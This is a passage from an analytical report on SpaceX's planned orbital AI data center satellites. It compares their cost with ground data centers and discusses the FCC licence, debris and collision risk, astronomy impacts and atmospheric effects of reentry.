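He assumes that a data center on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips, and that the satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt. To match that cost, building and launching the satellite can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. With Epoch's figure of $14,000 per kilowatt, the limit is $350. The July version of AI1 would be lighter, at about 22 kilograms per kilowatt, which raises the limit to around $630. At SpaceX's stated ratio, the limit would be $980. Halving the satellite's weight per kilowatt doubles the limit, so AI1's uncertain weight matters almost as much as the launch price.

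Turyshev then adds the cost of satellite failures and outdated chips. If 10 percent of satellites fail each year, five years of computing costs 27 percent more than it would if none failed. If chips on the ground also improve by 20 percent a year, the added cost rises to 93 percent. The second figure overstates the disadvantage of orbit, because chips in existing ground data centers also become outdated. However, a ground operator can put new chips in the old building, while SpaceX has to replace the whole satellite.

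Tomaswick reports that in Turyshev's later study, replacing only the computers in orbit cut the mass of replacement cargo by 43 percent but the cost of each completed calculation by only 10 percent, because the new processors and memory are so expensive. Replacing only the AI chips made computing cost 15 percent more than replacing all the computer hardware, because the old memory and networking slowed the new chips down. So SpaceX doesn't give up much by designing AI1 to be thrown away.

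### Why the published estimates disagree

Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, built a calculator that estimates the cost of a gigawatt of computing in orbit at $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground, according to *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, an article from February. That implies a ground cost of about $15 billion, which is close to Epoch's figure for everything except the chips, so he probably left the chips out. Adding $30 billion for chips to both figures would lower the ratio to about 1.6.

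Nishball and colleagues estimated that running one processor for an hour costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, according to the newsletter Macro Notes. The table lists the main estimates by date, with Bain's undated one last.

| When | Estimate by | Orbit compared with the ground | Launch price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google | Competitive around the mid-2030s | Under $200 needed |
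| February 2026 | McCalip | Almost 3 times, probably without chips | Not given in the article |
| March | BNP Paribas | Economically viable if launch prices fall enough | Under about $300 needed |
| May | Turyshev | Equal at best, before communications and failures | $250–1,000 needed, including construction |
| May | Forethought | $48.2, $35.0 or $30.3 billion over five years, against $36.8–42.5 billion | $250, $100 or $50 |
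| June | Nishball and colleagues | 3.6 times; equal in the late 2030s or around 2040 | Falls over time |
| August | Elbert and colleagues | 2.5–3 times now, 1.5–1.8 in five to ten years, 1.1–1.2 at best | $1,500 now, then about $500 |
| November | Turyshev's later paper | 1.19–1.29 times | $100 |
| Undated | Bain & Company | 1.5 times now; could favor orbit by the mid-2030s | $600 now, $50–100 needed |

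Launch prices explain much of the spread in cost estimates, but not all of it. Forethought and Elbert's team both start from $1,500 per kilogram today and think Starship could bring it to around $100. Yet Forethought is far more optimistic about orbit, even though its satellites are heavier. Its slow scenario implies about 41,000 tons per gigawatt, compared with 20,000 for Elbert's team.

The two studies' estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about satellites and failures. In Forethought's middle case, the satellites and their launches cost $9.4 billion per gigawatt over five years, or $6.8 billion without the allowance for dead chips. The lower figure works out to about $1.1 million for a 160-kilowatt satellite, including its launch but not its chips. Elbert and colleagues give a cost of $660–750 million per megawatt over 20 years, of which chips are about half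 and launches about a fifth. If operators replace satellites every five years, the remaining 30 percent is roughly $50 million per megawatt for each replacement, or $8 million for a 160-kilowatt satellite without its chips or launch.

Their chip costs are even more surprising at $330–375 million per megawatt (half of $660–750 million), which is more than their total for a ground data center, chips included ($230–300 million). They must therefore assume that an operator in orbit would need far more chips than one on the ground. Their forecasts use failure rates of 5 to 30 percent, and they warn that one failure may mean retiring a whole satellite. AI1 could probably keep running with some failed chips, so this assumption looks too pessimistic.

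A simple model shows how much each input affects the cost of computing in orbit. Suppose AI1 costs $2 million to build without its computer, weighs 3.6 tons, provides 160 kilowatts and costs $200 per kilogram to launch. Suppose also that it lasts as long as a ground server, is busy as much of the time, and loses enough chips to add 25 percent to the cost of the satellites and launches. A gigawatt in orbit would then cost $12.3 billion a year, 24 percent more than the $9.9 billion on the ground. Each row below changes only the assumptions listed in it.

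| Change | Orbit, per year | Compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.3 billion | 24% more |
| Launch at $1,500 per kg | $21.0 billion | 112% more |
| Launch at $50 per kg | $11.3 billion | 14% more |
| Satellite costs $1 million to build | $10.4 billion | 5% more |
| 40 kg per kilowatt, as Turyshev assumes | $13.4 billion | 35% more |
| Chips last only three years, which also raises the ground cost to $14.0 billion | $19.3 billion | 38% more |
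| Satellites are busy 10% less of the time | $13.7 billion for the same work | 38% more |
| Launch at $100 per kg and satellite at $1 million | $9.7 billion | 2% less |

The $2 million is a guess, and the model leaves out communications with the ground, insurance and fleet control, all of which would add to the cost of orbit. Still, it shows that cutting the launch price from $200 to $50 saves less than halving the cost of the satellite. Because a satellite carries millions of dollars' worth of chips, leaving it idle a tenth of the time would cost more than the cheaper launches would save.

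SpaceX could match the cost of computing on the ground before its competitors do. It would launch its satellites at cost, while Starcloud would have to buy launches, possibly from SpaceX. Elbert and colleagues also expect companies that make their own satellites, launch them and run the computers to keep the profits that would otherwise go to suppliers.

### Paying to skip the queue

The best counterargument to all of these figures is that builders will pay more to get computing capacity sooner. A site that waits years for a grid connection earns nothing in the meantime, however cheap its electricity will be. In parts of Britain and North America, securing power for a new data center can take 5 to 15 years, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). *Data centres in space* (March 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity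 due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025.

Nishball and colleagues estimate that opening a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $400–500 million, which works out to $4–5 billion per gigawatt per year. In the simple model, orbit costs about $2.4 billion a year more than the ground, or $12 billion over five years. A builder would therefore make more money in orbit if the satellites started work at least two and a half to three years before the ground site could. With a queue of 5 to 15 years on the ground, orbit would clearly be the better choice.

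But a builder can also skip the queue for a grid connection by generating its own power, which raises the cost of a site from $12–15 million per megawatt to more than $20 million, according to Nishball and colleagues. Spread over the life of the site, the extra $5–8 billion per gigawatt comes to $0.7–1 billion a year, less than half the extra cost of orbit in the model. Forethought finds that a site with its own solar panels and gas backup costs slightly less over five years than one on the grid ($36.8 billion compared with $37.6 billion). So speed justifies the cost of orbit only where gas turbines, permits and land are also unavailable.

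One argument for orbit is that each new ground site needs its own land, permits and turbines, while SpaceX could keep launching satellites under the same few federal approvals. The argument is stronger for the fiftieth gigawatt than for the first, because SpaceX still has to build up its factory and launch rate. Space Daily makes a similar point, that avoiding the wait for a grid connection does not give a satellite the capacity of a large data center. One AI1 could start work years before a delayed campus opens, but it would provide 160 kilowatts, while the campus might provide a gigawatt.

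Satellites bring their own delays. A gigawatt's worth of chips costs about $600 million a month whether or not the chips are running. If they spent three months going through assembly and testing, waiting for a rocket, and climbing to their final orbit, the delay would cost $1.8 billion, about as much as launching them at $100 per kilogram. Chips delivered to a finished building on the ground should start generating revenue sooner.

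Some customers might pay extra for other reasons. Elbert and colleagues expect orbit to win 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040, partly by serving governments that don't want sensitive data to pass through foreign countries. SpaceX's satellites seem a poor fit for this use, since a government outside the United States would be giving its data to an American company. Slow, routine work such as processing documents in bulk is a much larger market, but customers who need it have little reason to pay more.

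### What Musk's forecast requires

Musk forecast in February that space would be the cheapest place to run AI by early 2029 at the latest. Forethought adjusts this for his usual optimism and estimates three to five years, or 2029 to 2031, if Starship's development stays on track.

On the figures above, the forecast would need all of the following:

- launches to AI1's orbit at about $100 per kilogram, which means more than 25 flights per ship and booster at the likely payload, or fewer with a larger rocket;
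- a satellite that costs no more than about $1.1 million without its computer;
- a working life of about five years, with no more than about 9 percent of the computing power lost each year;
- enough customers to keep the satellites as busy as racks on the ground.

None of these is physically impossible, and a better result on one could make up for a worse result on another. If the satellite cost only $700,000 to build, for instance, SpaceX could afford $200 per kilogram for launches. A sharp rise in the cost of building on the ground would help too.

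Musk plans to launch the first AI1 in the fourth quarter of 2027, which would leave SpaceX little more than a year to make both the rocket and the satellite several times cheaper by 2029. SpaceX also couldn't confirm by then that the satellites last five years, because one launched in late 2027 won't reach that age until late 2032. It might reach a cost in 2029 that looks competitive, but that figure would still depend on an assumed working life.

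SpaceX may launch orbital data centers before they are cheaper than data centers on the ground. Forethought argues that it could make sense for the company to lose money on them at first, because for several years it may have the only rocket that can launch them cheaply. By the time competitors had a similar rocket, SpaceX would already have the factory, the customers and the best orbits.

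## Permission, collisions, the night sky and the atmosphere

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's request to launch up to a million data center satellites, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). None of the other American companies with similar plans has a license yet. The FCC said that any effects on astronomy or the environment were outside its jurisdiction, so it approved the constellation without considering them.

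### Who objected

The FCC opened the application for comment on 4 February and gave critics until 6 March to file objections. SpaceX answered them all in one document ten days later.

| Objector | Concern | SpaceX's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat | Crowded orbits and blocked launch routes | The satellites would take up only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km |
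| WISPA and Cambium Networks, from the wireless internet industry | Interference with microwave links on the ground | Radio is only a backup and would stay within existing power limits |
| NASA | Collisions, launch windows, lasers hitting sensitive instruments | SpaceX will share its orbits and schedules |
| American, British and international astronomy groups | Bright satellites, infrared and radio noise | SpaceX aims to make the satellites barely visible even in the darkest skies |
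| DarkSky and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility | No environmental review | The law doesn't cover operations in space |

SpaceX was polite to NASA and the astronomers but harsh towards its competitors, and even asked the FCC to cancel Viasat's licenses. It called its competitors' estimates of collision risk "baseless fearmongering." The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) complained, incorrectly, that SpaceX had used the phrase to dismiss environmental concerns.

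FCC chairman Brendan Carr seemed to side with SpaceX early on. Five days after Amazon asked the FCC to reject the application, he wrote on X that Amazon should worry about its own launch deadline, which it was going to miss by about 1,000 satellites.

In another bad sign for astronomers, the FCC licensed a Reflect Orbital satellite in July despite a petition from the American Astronomical Society. Reflect Orbital is a start-up that wants to sell reflected sunlight.

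### What the license requires

The FCC granted SpaceX only part of the exemption it had requested. The FCC required no bond, according to *Starmind: licensed, not proven* by Canales (2026), who used to work for Viasat. It did set deadlines, but they are much looser than the usual six years to deploy half of a constellation and nine to deploy all of it.

| By 25 November | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
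|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 |

A single AI1 would satisfy the FCC until 2035. But in the last two years of the schedule, SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year, about 37 times Gigasat's first target, while also replacing old ones.

Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the license doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites. Under the FCC's usual rules, a company that misses a deadline keeps the satellites it has in orbit but loses the right to launch the rest. SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and retired, which will let outsiders check Musk's claims.

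The license covers orbits from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, though SpaceX had applied for orbits up to 2,000 kilometers (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Four of the six permitted altitude bands carry an extra condition. *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that SpaceX must still give the FCC a debris plan for orbits above 600 kilometers.

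The first satellites will therefore probably fly a little lower than the 600 to 800 kilometers Musk gave in June. Boucher (2026) points out in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that this would put them just below some Canadian satellites. Canada's Radarsat satellites, which monitor sea ice and ships, use a dawn–dusk orbit at about 600 kilometers.

### What nobody has to weigh

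The FCC regulates satellites through its authority over radio, so its power to license a million of them rested on their backup radios.

Environmental groups wanted the FCC to apply the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions. SpaceX replied that the law exempts activities whose effects are entirely outside the United States, including satellites falling out of orbit, and that other agencies already review launches. Shortly before it approved Starmind, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA reviews, as SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reports.

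SpaceX's argument works well for a satellite in orbit but badly for one that burns up, because the smoke spreads through the atmosphere, including the part above the United States. In the same document, SpaceX promised to study how reentries affect the atmosphere. Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) quotes a critic who said the approval came "without any thought to the impacts on Earth." That criticism is unfair to SpaceX, which has at least promised research, but it reasonably describes what the FCC examined.

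No international body assigns orbits or limits how many satellites a country may launch. The Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for supervising SpaceX. Countries register satellite frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the intervals between the FCC's deadlines match the ITU's. The ITU coordinates radio use but not satellite traffic or pollution.

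This could become a practical problem in dawn–dusk orbits, because satellites can travel around them in either direction, crossing the equator northward at dawn or at dusk. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would meet almost head-on above the equator at about 15 kilometers per second. SpaceX, its American competitors and the Chinese companies with similar plans will have to agree on directions or altitudes voluntarily.

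### Collisions

A satellite's chance of being hit by small debris is proportional to its area. In *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, Marcy (2026) puts the solar panels of a current Starlink satellite at about 105 square meters. AI1's June design has about 600 square meters, so debris would hit it nearly six times as often. Most hits would only make a hole in a panel, but larger pieces are more dangerous. Marcy calculates that a one-kilogram object hitting at 10 kilometers per second delivers 50 million joules, about as much as 12 kilograms of TNT.

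A collision like that creates thousands of fragments, which can hit other satellites and create more. If this happens faster than the air drags fragments down, the debris keeps multiplying even if nobody launches anything else, which is called the Kessler syndrome.

In a dense ring of satellites, a first collision could lead to others. Each fragment starts on an orbit that returns to the collision point, so it crosses the ring there on every lap until drag or other forces shift its path. With satellites 4 kilometers apart, as in SpaceX's first sample layout, one passes the collision point about every half second.

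Working satellites in the same ring all move in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so they pose little danger to each other. The main risks are other spacecraft crossing the ring, old debris and satellites that can no longer steer.

SpaceX has a sensible plan for reducing these risks:

- It would release satellites at a low altitude and test them there, so that those with early faults fall back to Earth quickly.
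- Each satellite would carry enough propellant to dodge other objects and to leave orbit at the end of its life.
- SpaceX would publish predicted positions for every satellite, as it does about once an hour for Starlink.
- It would choose orbits whose tilts keep the spacing between shells steady over time.

Starlink's record is the best argument that the plan could work. In March SpaceX reported only one inactive satellite in orbit, out of more than 10,000, after over 20,000 satellite-years of operation. An FCC order from January noted that SpaceX failed to remove two second-generation Starlinks from orbit at the end of their missions in the first year, according to isstracker.pl's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*. The FCC was still satisfied enough to raise its limit on second-generation satellites to 15,000, according to the order itself.

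The figure of one inactive satellite somewhat understates Starlink's failures, because it leaves out dead satellites that have already fallen. Starlinks fly low enough for air drag to bring them down within a few years. Dead AI1 satellites in the lowest shells would also fall quickly, within 1.9 years from 585 kilometers by SpaceX's estimate. At 1,000 kilometers the air is tens of times thinner, so the same satellite would probably stay up for at least several decades.

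If SpaceX replaced 200,000 satellites a year and one in a thousand died before it could leave orbit, a fleet entirely at 585 kilometers would have at most about 380 dead satellites in orbit at any time. A fleet entirely at 1,000 kilometers would have about 4,000 after twenty years, and the number would still be rising. The extra condition on orbits above 600 kilometers therefore matters more than the total number of satellites in the license.

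Working satellites would also have to maneuver often to avoid collisions. SpaceX told the FCC that Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, when there were roughly 7,000 of them. That is about 40 a year for each satellite. At the same rate, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second. Starlink satellites already maneuver automatically, and many of their maneuvers are precautions against very unlikely collisions. But every maneuver changes a satellite's predicted path, so other operators have to check their own satellites' paths again. AI1's position would also be harder to predict than a Starlink satellite's if its larger panels give it more drag for its weight.

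### How many satellites fit

The highest estimate Nishball and colleagues cite for the capacity of low Earth orbit is a little over a million satellites. SpaceX, however, wrote that its own million satellites would leave room for several more constellations of the same size.

SpaceX got its figure of 0.005 percent by drawing a tube one kilometer wide around each of the roughly 1,500 orbital paths in its sample layout. Together the tubes fill about 54 million of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up. The arithmetic is correct, but the share of space filled is a limited measure of safety, because satellites can still collide where their paths cross.

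How many satellites can orbit safely depends on how many fail, how long the dead ones stay up, and how accurately operators can predict where everything will be. The estimated limit is much higher if nearly every satellite can steer until it burns up than if 1 percent die in orbit. AI1 has no failure record yet, so nobody can say whether a million of them would be safe. A few thousand in the lowest shells would be much like the existing Starlink constellation, although each satellite would be larger and so more likely to be hit.

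### The night sky

Most low satellites disappear from view an hour or two after sunset because they enter the Earth's shadow. Satellites in a dawn–dusk orbit fly along the edge of the shadow and stay lit almost all the time. They disappear only when the Earth's rotation puts them below the observer's horizon.

Marcy calculates that satellites 500 kilometers up disappear from view about 90 minutes after sunset and return 90 minutes before sunrise. At high latitudes they never set. His figure is most accurate near the equator. The satellites pass overhead at around six in the evening all year, while the time of sunset changes. At New York's latitude in midwinter, satellites at 600 kilometers would stay in view for about three hours after sunset, and the sky would already be nearly dark when they passed overhead.

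AI1 is 70 meters wide, so from the ground it would look like a moving point of light. Marcy's most alarming results don't apply to it because he models solar arrays 4 kilometers on each side that supply 5 gigawatts. Those arrays would look almost as wide as the Moon and shine about 100 times as brightly as the brightest stars.

His method still gives a rough estimate for AI1. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where lower numbers are brighter. The faintest stars most people can see are about magnitude 6, and current Starlinks are between 6 and 7.5. If brightness rises in proportion to panel area, AI1 would be between about 4.1 and 5.6, which is easy to see from a dark place but not from most cities.

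SpaceX's goal is magnitude 7, the limit that astronomers recommend. To reach it, by this estimate, AI1 would have to reflect 4 to 14 times less light towards the ground. That may be possible, because the panels face the sun and people looking up after sunset mostly see their dark backs. SpaceX is also testing ways to shade or tilt the body, radiators and panels, and says it has considered brightness in the design from the start. The target is voluntary because the FCC has no brightness rules.

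The number of satellites is a harder problem to solve than their brightness. SpaceX's March layout puts about 500,000 satellites in dawn–dusk orbits. When the rings pass directly overhead, about 78,000 of those satellites would be above the horizon, with 28,000 of them higher than 30 degrees. By comparison, a person with good eyesight can see around 4,500 stars under a perfectly dark sky. Even if every satellite met SpaceX's brightness target and was almost invisible to the eye, large telescopes would still record them as streaks.

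In CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*, one expert said that orbital data centers "would be visible from everybody's backyard." That warning is fair for people with dark skies if a full constellation misses the brightness target, but the first few hundred AI1s would hardly change the view.

### Infrared and radio

Shading can't hide the heat from the chips. A radiator at 57 °C glows most strongly at about 9 micrometers, an infrared wavelength that passes through the atmosphere well and that telescopes on the ground observe. Each AI1 would emit more than 100 kilowatts of infrared light whenever its chips were running, even in the Earth's shadow. SpaceX acknowledges the problem and is working with the National Science Foundation on a guideline like the one for visible light, but no widely accepted limit exists yet.

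Radio interference should be less of a problem if the satellites use radio only when their lasers fail. The American Astronomical Society worried that stray signals from so many transmitters would add up, and SpaceX replied that very few would be on at once. It also said Starlink had caused no reported cases of harmful interference to radio astronomy.

That reply covers only the transmitters, but electronics also leak radio waves. In 2024, astronomers using the LOFAR radio telescope in the Netherlands found that second-generation Starlinks leaked up to 32 times as strongly as earlier ones. AI1 would carry a full rack of processors and far more powerful electronics, so SpaceX would need to shield them and let astronomers measure the first satellites.

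### What burns up

If a million satellites weigh 2 tons each and last five years, 400,000 tons of them would burn up in the atmosphere every year. The July design may weigh 3.6 tons, which would raise the total to 720,000 tons a year.

Aluminum is the main concern. When a satellite burns up, some of its aluminum becomes tiny particles of aluminum oxide, which drift down slowly and can stay in the upper atmosphere for years. In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) modeled the effect of 10,000 tons of these particles a year, an amount they thought possible by 2040. In the model, the particles gathered over high latitudes, between about 10 and 30 kilometers up. They changed temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere by as much as 1.5 °C and weakened the winds that circle Antarctica. Those winds influence the ozone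 hole, so the particles could also affect its recovery.

Comparing the 400,000 tons directly with NOAA's 10,000 tons would exaggerate the difference, because the first figure is the mass of whole satellites and the second is only aluminum oxide. A 2024 study led by José Ferreira at the University of Southern California estimated that a 250-kilogram satellite made of 30 percent aluminum produces about 30 kilograms of oxide. At that rate, a million AI1s would produce 48,000 tons of oxide a year, nearly five times what NOAA modeled. If all their aluminum turned into oxide, they would produce about 227,000 tons a year, 23 times NOAA's figure.

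AI1's composition is unknown, and its silicon panels and copper parts would produce other particles whose effects scientists understand even less. Five times the material would not necessarily have five times the effect. But these amounts are so far beyond what NOAA studied that nobody can say they would be harmless.

Some parts might also reach the ground. US guidelines allow a 1 in 10,000 chance that an uncontrolled reentry injures or kills someone. If 200,000 satellites reentered each year and each only just met that limit, they would cause about 20 casualties a year. SpaceX would have to steer them towards empty ocean or make sure they burn up completely, including the dense half-ton computer in each one.

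### Launches compared with data centers on the ground

Replacing 400,000 tons of satellites a year would take 4,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each. Each flight burns more than 5,000 tons of propellant, about a fifth of it methane, and produces roughly 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide, so the launches would emit about 12 million tons a year.

Data centers on the ground would emit much more than the launches if they used ordinary grid power. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centers caused 61 million tons of emissions in 2023, when they drew an average of 20.1 gigawatts. At that rate, data centers drawing 120 gigawatts, the amount a million AI1s would provide, would emit about 364 million tons a year, 30 times as much as the launches.

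Data centers on the ground would also use about 390 billion liters of water a year for cooling, plus almost 5 trillion at power plants and reservoirs, based on the laboratory's figures. The satellites need no cooling water.

So SpaceX has a strong case on carbon and water if the alternative is ground data centers powered by today's grid. The case would be much weaker if those data centers ran mostly on solar power and recycled their cooling water. The calculation also leaves out the emissions from making the satellites and their replacements.

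The soot and water vapor that rockets release directly into the stratosphere are a bigger worry than their carbon dioxide. Soot can absorb sunlight there for years because no rain washes it out. Methane engines should make less soot than the kerosene engines on Falcon 9, but scientists have few measurements from rockets as large as Starship. Reusing Starship's upper stage avoids burning one up on every flight, but each reentry still creates nitrogen oxides, which can damage ozone.

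SpaceX has promised to start with far fewer satellites than its license allows, time some reentries so that scientists can observe them, and make any necessary adjustments before expanding. This is a good way to learn about the effects while they are small. But in its March reply, SpaceX didn't name a level of pollution at which it would slow down or stop.
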